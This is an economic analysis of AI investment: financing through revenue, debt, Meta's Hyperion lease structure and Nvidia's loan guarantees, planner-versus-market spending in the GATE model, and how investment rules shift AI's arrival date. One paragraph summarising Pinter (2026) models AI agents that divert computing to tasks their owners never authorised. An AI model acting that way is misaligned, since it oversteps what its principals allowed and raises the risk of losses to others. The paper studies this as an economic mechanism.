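An AI company might expect $20 billion of revenue this year and plan to invest $12 billion, but then take in only $15 billion. In one case, a fire closed a data center for a few months and the customers will be back. In the other, a quarter of the customers have left for good, and the company now expects $20 billion of revenue two years from now instead of $40 billion.

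| Role of revenue | Investment rule | After the fire | After customers leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 60% of this year's revenue | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Evidence | 30% of the revenue expected in two years | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| Security | 20% of revenue, plus new loans until total debt is twice revenue | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Only the evidence rule distinguishes between the two events, because a fire has no bearing on demand.

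The security rule cuts investment by far the most. The company already owes $32 billion. Its debt limit would have been $40 billion with revenue of $20 billion, but is now $30 billion, so it has to repay $2 billion out of the $3 billion it can spare. After the fire, revenue recovers the next year, the limit returns to $40 billion, and the company can invest $14 billion, compared with only $3 billion after losing customers.

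Borrowing doesn't seem to smooth investment much in practice, though a sensible bank would probably lend to a company after a fire. Fazzari and colleagues found that debt tended to rise with earnings in 43 of the 49 low-dividend companies, so borrowing made the swings in available money larger.

### Money from other businesses and shareholders

Outside finance makes AI spending depend less on AI revenue and more on the source of the money. Meta can build data centers with advertising revenue whether or not anyone pays for its AI, but a slump in advertising could then reduce its AI spending even in a year when AI was doing well. Cloud profits are less independent of AI revenue, because some of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud income comes from AI companies that rent their computers.

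The Bank for International Settlements notes that leading technology companies used to pay for much of their investment from operating cash flow, but that AI has made their investment too large to fund this way. The rating agency S&P expects each of six large companies to spend more cash in 2026 and 2027 than its operations generate, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

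New shares are the most flexible source, because shareholders don't demand repayment or collateral. A company with no revenue can keep selling shares as long as buyers believe in its future. Their beliefs can also be partly self-fulfilling. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models this with an investment rule in which

growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

where ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuations and δ is depreciation. If investors become optimistic, q jumps and companies build. AI then takes over tasks from workers, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a larger share as they get richer. Their saving eventually pushes interest rates down, and low interest rates justify the high valuations that started the boom. If investors lose confidence along the way, the same economy can fall back to a state with little AI.

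In theory, AI investment could therefore outrun revenue for years without anyone making a mistake, and then collapse without any bad news about the technology. One of the necessary conditions is that capital doesn't become obsolete too quickly, which is hard to meet in an industry that relies on chips.

A company can repay bonds from its whole income, so bonds also let Meta or Alphabet invest ahead of AI revenue. They help AI labs much less, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and a lender would have to rely mostly on AI revenue for repayment.

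### How data centers borrow on a tenant's name

According to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), labs get around this by renting computing from hyperscalers, whose promise to pay is good enough to support the construction loans. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that this in effect gives the labs the use of the hyperscalers' creditworthiness as well as their chips.

A campus that draws 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing equipment, with the rest going to the building and its power supply. Announced and planned projects in the United States could cost a thousand times as much in total by 2032. That would be about 2.8% of GDP a year, compared with 2.4% for the railroads between 1865 and 1890. Companies won't build everything they announce, so the total is better read as a measure of ambition than as a forecast.

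Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that outside capital will cover more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for the hyperscalers' extra computing in 2025–2028. Equity would provide about 60% of the total and debt 40%, with most of the debt coming from private credit funds, which lend money raised from investors. Hyperscalers mostly buy the computing equipment themselves, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power supply, where debt is often 70–80% of the value. Lenders prefer these assets because chips lose value faster than aircraft or buildings, which makes them poor collateral for long loans.

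Meta's Hyperion data center is the main example. It will cost about $30 billion, and the financing works like this:

1. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion.
2. The joint venture, called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from investors in October 2025, so debt covers about 90% of the cost.
3. Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029 under five four-year leases, and its rent will repay the debt by 2049.
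4. Meta can leave at the end of any lease. If it does, Beignet sells what Meta gives up, and Meta makes up any shortfall below a guaranteed price.

The last promise is a residual value guarantee. For example, if the guaranteed price were $20 billion when Meta left and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. Meta would most likely leave when demand for data centers is weak, so the sale price would probably be low and the payment large. The guarantee therefore removes much of the value of being able to leave when a four-year lease ends, which is the kind of option to stop that real-options theory recommends.

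Lenders to Beignet need Meta to stay solvent, which it could do on advertising alone even if AI failed. S&P rated the debt only one notch below Meta's own. Under current accounting rules, neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet. In return, Beignet pays at least one percentage point more interest than Meta would have paid. This adds over $5 billion during the life of the loan, which Meta covers through higher rent.

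Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this cost to protect its credit rating and its share price, since investors value it as a software company rather than an infrastructure builder. The motive is plausible, but the argument that the benefit far outweighs the cost holds only if shareholders overlook a commitment that rating agencies have publicly discussed. Meta may also value the right to leave, even with the guarantee attached.

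Such arrangements are now common enough that reported debt is a poor measure of companies' financial commitments. The Federal Reserve found that seven companies have about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that don't count as debt on their balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Mark Habib of S&P said in October that hyperscalers also back some smaller AI companies in ways they may not disclose, and that S&P has no estimate of how much debt this involves. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to call this a danger to the financial system, but expects losses to spread widely if demand is lower than expected, because the same few companies appear throughout the chain.

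### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, helps its customers pay for them in several ways. It buys shares in AI labs and guarantees loans for data centers. For smaller cloud companies, it reassures lenders by promising to pay for a minimum share of a data center's capacity, and it takes part of the revenue above that minimum, according to *The Guarantor of Last Resort* (Sridharan and Raghavendra, 2026). *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report, explains that chip designers also often guarantee the resale value of chips that serve as collateral.

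The largest guarantee, for up to $105 billion, supports a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will rent. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to use only Nvidia equipment there. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing are under way. Nvidia expects $150–200 billion of revenue from each generation of hardware at the site, so the guarantee could be profitable even with a fair chance that Nvidia will have to pay.

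Supplier finance can be sensible because Nvidia probably understands the demand for chips better than a bank does. *黄仁勋回来了，英伟达的信用担保风险还在* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports Nvidia's own explanation that many customers are growing faster than their finances and credit allow. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, has contracts for about $132.5 billion of future revenue but has to build the data centers first.

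AI revenue is harder to interpret when suppliers finance their customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab. The lab pays a cloud company $10 billion for computing, and the cloud company buys $6 billion of chips from the chipmaker. The lab's users pay it $2 billion. Together, the three companies report $18 billion of AI revenue, nine times what users paid.

Part of this is the double counting that happens in any supply chain. If users had paid the lab $10 billion and the chipmaker had invested nothing, the total would have been $26 billion, or 2.6 times what users paid. The rest is the chipmaker's own money returning to it as sales. A forecaster who expects companies to reinvest 60% of the reported $18 billion would predict $10.8 billion of investment, but at the same rate users' payments would support only $1.2 billion. Modelers can avoid most of this problem by counting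 only what final users pay.

A guarantee is harder to spot than an investment because a bank makes the loan, the chipmaker pays nothing unless the borrower defaults, and the sale looks like any other. The distortion has limits. Sridharan and Raghavendra report that AI labs will account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, so most of its sales will go to other buyers, though some of those buyers rent their chips to labs.

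### A rule with a borrowing limit

Both views fit into one rule. Let I* be what a company would invest, given its beliefs about AI, if it could always raise the money. Then

investment = the smaller of I* and (mR + A + λR − D)

R is AI revenue, and m is the share of it left after running costs. A is money from other businesses and from selling new shares, λ is how much lenders will lend per dollar of yearly revenue, and D is the company's existing debt. If A is very large, the limit never restricts investment and the company invests with foresight, but revenue determines how much it invests when I* is always above the limit.

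The limited case isn't quite the plain reinvestment rule, though. If a company has no other source of money and always borrows as much as it can, its existing debt is λ times last year's revenue, so

investment = m × R + λ × (R − last year's R)

The growth of revenue therefore matters as well as its level. With m at 0.2 and λ at 2, as in the earlier example, the reinvestment ratio varies widely:

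| Revenue this year | Investment as a multiple of revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Triples | 1.53 |
| Doubles | 1.20 |
| Grows 20% | 0.53 |
| Stays the same | 0.20 |

If revenue goes from $10 billion to $30 billion, the company can invest $46 billion. If revenue then grows to $36 billion, the company can invest only $19.2 billion, so investment falls by nearly 60% in a year when revenue rises by 20%. A modeler who measured the reinvestment ratio during a boom and kept it constant would badly overestimate spending once growth slowed.

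Lenders' beliefs also affect λ, so the limit can tighten before revenue changes. On November 25, 2026, the annual price of five-year insurance against a CoreWeave default reached 15.34% of the insured amount. A company whose lenders are that worried will struggle to borrow against contracts it could easily have borrowed against a year earlier. Optimism raises I*, share prices and λ together, and a scare lowers all three, so it is hard to tell from spending alone whether companies have changed their minds or run out of credit.

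The limit probably matters little for Alphabet and a great deal for CoreWeave, so applying one rule to the whole industry would be a mistake. Guarantees also raise a weak company's limit by using up part of a strong one's. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose orders and have to pay on its guarantees at the same time, leaving it with less credit to extend to the other customers relying on it.

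## Would private investors spend what a social planner would?

A company with perfect foresight and unlimited credit would probably still spend less on AI than the planner in *GATE*, because the company invests for its own income and the planner invests for everyone's. In some markets, both aims lead to the same spending. AI mostly isn't such a market, though some of its features make companies spend less than a planner would and others make them spend more.

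### When a market matches the planner

Suppose a $30,000 chip loses 30% of its capacity each year and investors require a 10% return. Leaving aside electricity and the falling price of new chips, the chip has to earn $12,000 a year to be worth buying. The companies in Wachter and Wachter's model follow the same condition:

expected yearly output from one more dollar of capital = r + δ

where r is the required return and δ is depreciation. A planner would also stop buying chips once another one would add less than $12,000 of output. If many companies compete to rent out chips, the rent settles at what one more chip is worth to customers, so private investors stop at the same point.

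Economists call the general version of this result the first welfare theorem. For a market to match a planner's choice, it needs four things:

- People can trade everything they care about, including insurance against AI arriving late. Amodei's remark that no hedge on Earth could save Anthropic from overestimating its revenue describes a missing market of this kind.
- Nobody's investment helps or harms people who have no part in the deal.
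- Every company is too small to affect prices.
- Investors share the planner's beliefs. If they disagree, the most optimistic may spend more than a planner who averaged everyone's views.

*GATE* says the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive, but that research will probably be an exception. In the review for Epoch AI, Golub points out that this exception would disappear if inventors could sell their ideas for what they are worth.

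Foresight doesn't help to meet most of these conditions. In the earlier example, getting full automation a year sooner was worth $30.7 trillion, or $3.1 trillion to investors who would collect only a tenth of the gains:

| | Planner, counting everyone's gains | Market, counting investors' own income |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Pays up to $30.7 trillion to gain the year, as in *GATE* | Pays up to $3.1 trillion to gain the year |
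| No foresight | Invests a fixed share of what society gets from AI now | Invests a fixed share of what AI companies earn now, as in I = bR |

The most anyone would pay falls by 90% from left to right in the top row, even though everyone agrees about when AI will arrive.

### Ideas that rivals can copy

When a lab discovers a better way to train models, its rivals often learn the method from papers, departing staff or the product. The lab pays for the research but gets only part of the benefit, so it does less research than a planner would.

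Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly rivals catch up by tracking 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. A leading version's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in its first year. Newer versions from rivals took about four fifths of what it lost. At that rate, a version that cost between $100 million and $1 billion to train needs annualized revenue of roughly $0.3–3 billion within a month of launch to recover that cost. A model developer's lead in the underlying ability to build good models lasts longer, shrinking by about 40–50% a year.

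Such rapid turnover doesn't necessarily mean that companies invest too little. Part of what a new version earns comes from rivals' customers, which is a gain for the company and a loss for the rivals. This "business stealing" encourages too much investment. But users also get better AI than they pay for, and a company that ignores their gain will invest too little. With standard assumptions about demand and pricing, Zhang and colleagues find that

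business stealing / users' unpaid gain = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

where s is the market share of a typical leading developer, 27%, and s₀ is the 19% that goes to none of the three leaders. The ratio is 0.74, so the users' gain is larger, and a planner would value a small improvement in capability 17% more than the company does. Other estimates of how buyers respond to prices give ratios between 0.15 and 0.89, which all point the same way.

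The calculation holds rivals' behavior fixed and covers buyers who can leave more easily than most. But it uses real sales data, and the gap it finds is modest. A 17% difference in value would justify somewhat more spending on models, but nowhere near $25 trillion.

### Gains that go to users

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given quality of AI falls about 70% a year, mostly because new models arrive. Users benefit from the lower prices, but any gain they keep can't also repay investors.

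For an ordinary chip purchase this causes no mismatch with the planner. A small buyer doesn't affect the market price, and the last chip still earns what it is worth. The difficulty arises with large upfront costs, such as training a model. Suppose users would get $40 billion of value from a model that costs almost nothing to run. The outcome depends on whether anyone else can offer one as good:

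| | Company earns | Users gain | Value nobody gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several equally good models | $0 | $40 billion | $0 |
| A single seller | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

(The second row assumes a straight-line demand curve and one price for everyone. Some people who would benefit from the model don't buy it at that price.)

If training costs $25 billion, a planner would train the model but no company would, even with a monopoly. Charging different customers different prices would help a company recover that cost, as would signing contracts before training starts. A company with an advertising business might also earn something from users who pay nothing.

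A related problem could affect the whole economy. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and shrink the consumer market, which could leave AI innovators with too little return. This could happen even to companies that can stop others from copying their work, because they still need customers.

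### *GATE*'s research wedge

The optional research wedge in *GATE*, ξ, can be anywhere from 2 to 20, with a default of 8. The planner makes its plans as though only a fraction 1/ξ of research spending counted:

perceived growth of efficiency = constant × (efficiency so far)^(−φ) × (research spending / ξ)^λ

In Potlogea and Ho's test, a wedge of 10 barely changed first-year investment, mainly because the wedge applies only to research on hardware and software. The planner still counts everything a chip produces, whether the chip is training a model or doing accounting work, and chips make up about two thirds of AI spending at the start of the simulation.

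The wedge is also much weaker than its name suggests. With λ at 0.14, dividing research spending by 10 reduces the growth it appears to produce by only 28%, since 10^(−0.14) is 0.72. If the value of better efficiency stays the same, the planner's best research budget falls by about 31%. Dividing the whole return by 10 would reduce that budget by 93%:

| Wedge | Research budget when ξ divides spending | Research budget when ξ divides the return |
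|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% of the original | 45% |
| 8 | 71% | 9% |
| 10 | 69% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 3% |

(The paper's formula for the extra growth from another dollar of research seems to omit a factor of 1/ξ. Taken literally, a wedge of 10 would make research look seven times more productive, which is clearly not the intention.)

The paper also explains the wedge in two ways. In the main text, the wedge reduces the productivity of research, to imitate a market in which companies capture only part of the benefit. In a footnote and the appendix, the wedge is a planner's mistaken belief that research is less productive than it is. The computer finds the best plan under that belief, then runs it in a world where research productivity is unchanged. The planner never notices that technology is improving faster than expected.

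A real lab would usually be in neither situation. It may know how useful its research is and still spend less on it, because rivals will get most of the benefit. Chip buyers would also anticipate the progress that comes from everyone's combined research. *GATE*'s mistaken planner, by contrast, expects slower hardware progress, which gives it less reason to wait for better chips and may offset part of the cut in spending.

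A more realistic wedge would cover training as well. As with research, one company pays for a training run and its rivals soon catch up, but under the current setting that company captures the full value of the result. So Potlogea and Ho's test is weak evidence that private incentives hardly matter.

### Few sellers and the temptation to build less

A company with a large market share has a reason to restrict its capacity, because renting out more computing lowers the price of what it already rents out. Suppose that a 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%, and that N equal companies each choose their capacity, taking the others' as given. Then

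total capacity / planner's capacity = (1 − 1/(2N))²

| Companies | Compared with the planner | Compared with a single company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.0 times |
| 2 | 56% | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 69% | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 77% | 3.1 times |
| Very many | 100% | 4.0 times |

Amodei expects three or four companies to survive. In this example, three companies would build 2.8 times as much as their shareholders would jointly prefer, but still less than a social planner would, because the planner also counts the benefits to customers.

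A dominant company might nevertheless spend more on improving its AI, since it keeps more of the proceeds. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI developers and renewable energy, the incentive to expand computing is stronger when profits are concentrated than when developers compete. Market power can therefore reduce the number of chips that serve customers while increasing the number that train new models, and it could make arrival dates earlier or later.

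### Racing for the same prize

Competition can also push spending above what a planner would choose. Suppose the winner of a race gets a $1 trillion market, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Three equal companies will spend $667 billion between them. If $100 billion would have produced the same technology just as soon, the other $567 billion affects only which company wins.

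Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz were among the economists who developed the theory of patent races around 1980. In the review for Epoch AI, Golub suggests that the hope of monopoly profits could work like a research subsidy in AI, because companies overinvest at first to strengthen their claim to those profits.

Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the Bank for International Settlements estimates the size of this effect in *The AI investment race* (2026). Companies in the model compete for a few dominant positions, and they make the boom more fragile by borrowing and by investing in one another. When the model is calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times that level where demand is less elastic. The rush to commit early also makes a bust more likely.

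The bank had given a similar warning in its annual report. According to Fortune (2026), it accepted that AI saves 20–50% of the time on the tasks researchers have studied, but worried that too many companies were making the same bet. The bank's economists looked at the surplus of the whole AI sector. That is the right measure for shareholders and lenders, but it leaves out users' gains, which can make spending worthwhile even when the spending lowers the sector's profits.

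The apparent waste also depends on the prize being worth roughly what companies think. If AI turns out to be far more valuable than the company accounts imply, much of that waste would have been useful capacity, and if demand disappoints, the waste will be larger. A race doesn't guarantee more research than a planner would want, either. Zhang and colleagues simulated a simplified race to release new models and found that the planner released more often than the competing companies did.

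### Expected taxes and regulation

Suppose a data center costs $100 billion to build and next year will be worth $300 billion if AI succeeds and nothing if it fails, with even odds. At a discount rate of 10%, its expected value today exceeds its cost by about $36 billion. If investors expect the government to take 40% of the profit when AI succeeds, their payoff in that case falls from $300 billion to $220 billion, and they expect only to break even.

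The tax only moves money from shareholders to the government, so a planner would still build. It deters investors largely because the government taxes their gains without sharing their losses. If the government also refunded 40% of losses, the project would be worth $18 billion to investors and they would go ahead. Subsidies can push investment above the planner's level in the same way.

Expected regulation is harder to classify. A rule that blocks worthwhile data centers makes private spending too low, but one that prevents damage makes investors account for harm to others that they would otherwise ignore.

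### How much of the gap is underinvestment?

Wachter and Wachter put the capital expenditure of five large technology companies at $381 billion in 2025. The planner in *GATE* would have spent about 66 times as much on AI. Potlogea and Ho take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little.

Private incentives could in principle explain much of it. In Wachter and Wachter's model, letting investors keep only part of the return would multiply the capital they want by

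(share of the return they keep)^(1/(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income. With α at 0.35, investors who keep half of the return want about a third as much capital, and those who keep a tenth want only 3% as much. But it is hard to see why the owner of a data center would lose nine tenths of the return. The owner rents out computing at the market price, and imitation mainly hurts the companies that develop the models.

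If the $381 billion was 1.5 times the efficient amount, as estimates of the race suggest, the efficient amount was about $254 billion, roughly a hundredth of the investment recommended in *GATE*. Most of that gap comes from the two models' different projections of what AI will be worth and how soon, since research spillovers and market power can't plausibly account for a factor of 100.

Most of the gap therefore probably comes from a difference in beliefs, possibly combined with limits on how fast anyone can build. If investors are right to expect less from AI than *GATE*'s planner does, their caution isn't a market failure. The case for underinvestment is stronger for research that rivals can copy, because the problem exists even if everybody agrees about AI's prospects. That is a reason to fund such research, but it has little bearing on whether the world should buy trillions of dollars'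 worth of chips.

### Harms that investors don't pay for

Golub doubts that companies do too little AI research, because they also ignore the harm it might do to others. The review mentions weapons, biological hazards and political instability. *GATE*'s planner does not account for such harms, because the only thing that can go wrong in the model is that automation takes longer than hoped.

Charles Jones, and separately Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, published papers in 2024 on how to weigh the benefits of such technologies against their risks. For a rough calculation, suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it, and the world consumes about $80 trillion a year. The next 40 years of everyone's life are then worth about $8,200 trillion at a 5% discount rate. Reaching full automation a year sooner is worth at most $30.7 trillion in the earlier example, so it isn't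 worth adding more than about 0.4 percentage points to the chance that everybody dies.

That leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for caution, and any lives that earlier AI would save, which would weaken it. Investors have much less reason to be careful. They would die too, but each adds only slightly to the danger and bears a tiny part of the total loss.

Extra consumption does less good as people get richer, so there is also a limit to the risk that great wealth can justify. With *GATE*'s default θ of 1.45 and the same value of life, a planner would refuse a one-time gamble with more than a 27% chance of extinction, however rich the survivors became. With θ at 3, the limit is about 8%.

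Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, solves for a market equilibrium in which AI capacity itself creates danger. Companies' AI agents divert some computing to tasks their owners never authorized, and more diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely. In an economy with one sector, companies can buy too much AI capacity for three reasons:

- When everyone buys more, wages rise. Useful work then earns less profit, and agents divert more computing.
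- A greater risk of loss lowers the expected profit from useful work but not the agents' reward for diversion.
- Everyone suffers the additional losses, whoever caused them.

Adding a second sector can reverse the result. In Pinter's example, using more AI to make devices makes software relatively scarce and expensive, so the agents that write software divert less. Total diversion falls, which means the market has bought too little AI for making devices. A tax on AI capacity could therefore help in one sector and do harm in another. Pinter also asked leading language models for plausible values for the one-sector version. With those values, the danger of a common loss added little to diversion. The models' answers are hardly independent evidence, but the result suggests that the mechanism need not be strong today.

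The danger may depend more on the pace of research than on the number of chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interests, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

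Each lab counts only its share of the danger it creates and fears losing the prize if it slows down. At the racing pace, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (close to the probability of catastrophe when small) by 0.083. Without the fear of losing, a lab would slow down whenever a month's delay reduced the hazard by more than 0.0075, so the gap between the two figures must be due to competition.

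This isn't evidence that the contest is that strong, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chooses the contest's strength so that labs put half of their computing into research. Delay also reduces danger only if safety research advances in the meantime, as it does in the model. Otherwise, a slower transition can mean more months of exposure to dangerous AI.

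Sharing research has an unusual effect here. If every lab immediately published its discoveries, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. The labs would slow to the coordinated pace. The spillovers that make companies do too little research in a safe world would help to prevent them from going too fast in this one. (Gan recognizes that real open-source releases come late and also help foreign rivals.)

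A planner who wanted AI to arrive more slowly could still build as many data centers as the market does, but use less of their computing power to develop more capable AI. In Gan's model, the labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they decide, and whatever they don't use for that development goes to customers or safety research.

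## How far the investment rule moves the arrival date

The planner in *GATE* raises AI spending about eightyfold in its first year. At recent rates of technical progress, it would reach transformative AI about three years before companies that only reinvest what AI earns, and fast-growing revenue could shrink that lead to almost nothing.

### What a multiple of spending is worth

Suppose AI crosses its threshold once the world buys enough effective compute in a single year. The amount it buys is the year's spending times the effective compute per dollar, which grows at a continuous rate g as chips and algorithms improve. If spending stays constant, AI arrives after

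ln(threshold / today's yearly effective compute) / g years

If everyone spends m times as much from now on, today's effective compute is m times larger, and the wait is shorter by

years saved = ln(m) / g

The threshold cancels out. Spending ten times as much saves the same number of years whether AI needs a thousand times today's effective compute or a billion times. Each further doubling of the budget also saves the same amount of time, although it costs twice as much as the one before. (If spending would have grown anyway, at a rate s, the saving falls to ln(m) / (g + s).)

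The rate g matters as much as the multiple, and estimates of it differ widely. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023, though the gains came in spurts. For algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold progress a year in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and 3.5-fold or tenfold when later stages are included. Combining threefold progress in algorithms with 1.4-fold progress in chips gives 4.2-fold progress a year. With tenfold progress in algorithms, the total is about fifteenfold.

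| Increase in spending | Years saved if efficiency grows 1.75-fold a year (Cotra's rates in 2020) | 4.2-fold a year | 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 25 times | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 80 times | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Spending had a large effect on the date in the older fixed schedules partly because their authors expected efficiency to improve so slowly.

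### An illustration with five spending paths

The numbers in this comparison are illustrative, not a forecast. Under its assumptions, AI arrives when yearly effective compute reaches 10,000 times today's level, efficiency per dollar rises 4.2-fold a year, and spending cannot exceed 25 times today's amount. For the five technology companies that invested $381 billion in 2025, that limit would be about $9.5 trillion a year, nearly 9% of GWP.

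| Spending | Level on arrival, compared with today | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1 times | 6.4 |
| Grows 1.5 times a year | 7.6 times | 5.0 |
| Doubles every year | 20 times | 4.3 |
| Triples every year | 25 times | 4.2 |
| Jumps to the ceiling immediately | 25 times | 4.2 |

If spending stays constant, efficiency has to improve 10,000-fold, which takes 6.4 years at 4.2-fold a year. If spending grows 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 1.5 × 4.2 = 6.3-fold a year and reaches the same 10,000-fold increase in 5.0 years. If spending jumps immediately to 25 times today's level, efficiency has to improve only 400-fold, which takes 4.2 years.

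Companies that triple their spending each year reach the ceiling after 2.9 years. They then have to wait for efficiency to reach 400 times today's level, so they cross the threshold on the same day as the investors who jumped straight to the ceiling. Because the threshold applies to one year's effective compute, the chips that the early investors bought in the first three years don't count toward it. Spending reaches the ceiling in time if it grows by a factor of about 2.2 or more a year.

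Revenue-driven reinvestment can match foresight even if AI companies don't know what is coming. Their revenue has recently grown about threefold a year, so if they keep reinvesting the same share of it, their spending also triples each year. They also spend about half as much in total as the investors whose spending jumped. On these assumptions, an investor with perfect foresight would wait and raise spending just before it mattered, rather than jump.

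Slow revenue growth delays AI's arrival. If revenue grows 1.5-fold a year, AI arrives ten months later than it would with an immediate jump. If revenue doesn't grow at all, AI arrives 2.2 years later, the longest possible delay in this example unless spending falls.

### Changing the assumptions

Early spending is useless in the illustration because of how simple the assumptions are. Changing them one at a time gives these dates:

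| Years until arrival if spending | Stays constant | Grows 1.5 times a year | Doubles | Triples | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Research spending speeds up progress | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Threshold in cumulative compute | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Two-year lead time | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Threshold 10,000 times higher | 12.8 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

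If part of the money pays for research, early spending makes every later dollar more productive, which widens the gap between the two arrival dates. These dates assume that the growth rate of efficiency rises with spending to the power of 0.14, the exponent in *GATE*, so spending 25 times as much makes efficiency grow 57% faster. The arrival date is then about seven months earlier if investors jump now than if companies triple their spending. The calculation ignores the way past progress slows further progress, so it probably overstates the advantage of jumping now.

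**Cumulative compute.** AI may need a certain total of effective compute, added up over the years. Early purchases then count toward the total, but surprisingly little, because a dollar spent in year four buys about 300 times as much effective compute as a dollar spent today. The jump brings AI only twelve days sooner than tripling does (rounding makes the difference look larger in the table).

**Adjustment costs** work in both directions. They reduce the advantage of trying to multiply capacity by 25 overnight, which nobody can really do, but they also penalize companies that wait for revenue and then have to hurry. With the cost formula in *GATE*, and ignoring depreciation, growing to 25 times today's capacity costs about $15 per dollar's worth of chips if the expansion takes four years and about $205 if it takes two. The formula looks too steep, though, because US computing capacity tripled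 each year in 2024 and 2025, and a dollar bought more of it each time.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Investors who order everything today lose nothing from this wait, because they don't need the capacity until year four. Companies that order according to current revenue always have capacity that lags their revenue by two years. If revenue triples, they arrive four months later than the investors who order everything today, and if it doubles, ten months later. The gap closes again if they order for the revenue they expect in two years.

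Raising the threshold while leaving the ceiling unchanged helps the revenue-driven companies, because they have ten years to reach the ceiling and even 1.5-fold growth is enough. Without a ceiling, a higher threshold hurts the slower-growing companies. The gap in arrival dates between tripling and 1.5-fold growth has longer to accumulate, and it roughly doubles, from 1.4 years to 2.7.

The spending ceiling may also depend on the investment rule. Foresighted investors might be willing to spend 25 times as much as today when AI revenue could support only five times as much. That fivefold difference would delay arrival by 1.1 years. I find a lower ceiling a more realistic source of delay than a slower rise in spending, since revenue can stall at a level that foresighted investors would be willing to exceed.

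A delay in building hardware also delays arrival by less than its own length. Epoch AI expected growing lead times to push OpenAI's first trillion dollars' worth of computing from 2030 to 2035. If OpenAI's computing grew steadily toward that total, it would be worth about $120 billion in 2030. But efficiency would keep improving 4.2-fold a year, so OpenAI would reach the effective compute of a 2030 trillion-dollar cluster only about 14 months late.

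### A quarter of world output and the year 2034

The published sensitivity tests mostly vary how much people spend or how fast computing grows. They rarely replace one investment rule with another and compare the arrival dates.

Potlogea and Ho come closest to measuring how far the investment rule moves the arrival date, by comparing *GATE*'s default run with a run that has all three optional restraints on. In the restrained run, growth is 12% when 40% of tasks are automated, which roughly matches the fastest growth in East Asia during the 20th century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

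The comparison gives growth rates at particular levels of automation, but no arrival dates. The published figure would be the same whether an economy reached 12% growth in 2028 or 2038. The comparison also changes three things at once, and one of them, stopping workers from changing jobs, mainly affects how much output automation produces.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the missing delay. If the research wedge and investors' uncertainty kept AI investment at 15% of GWP instead of 24%, as they do in the first year, AI would arrive about half a year later at *GATE*'s initial rates of progress. The delay would be longer once progress slowed.

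The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reports in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that *GATE* with median parameters predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034. Davidson's model, updated with recent data on computing and algorithms, gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, although its spending on a training run never goes much above 1% of world output.

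So the planner who invests a quarter of world output doesn't get the earliest arrival date. The two models differ in many ways, but software probably explains much of this. In *GATE*, software efficiency improves 70% in the first year and then becomes increasingly hard to improve, while recent estimates start at threefold progress a year. Over five years, threefold rather than 1.7-fold annual progress compounds to a 17-fold difference, which would take a 17-fold increase in spending to offset.

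### When computing grows more slowly

A one-time cut in spending delays every milestone by the same amount, but a lasting fall in the growth rate delays later milestones more. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was one year away takes two years to arrive, and one that was four years away takes eight.

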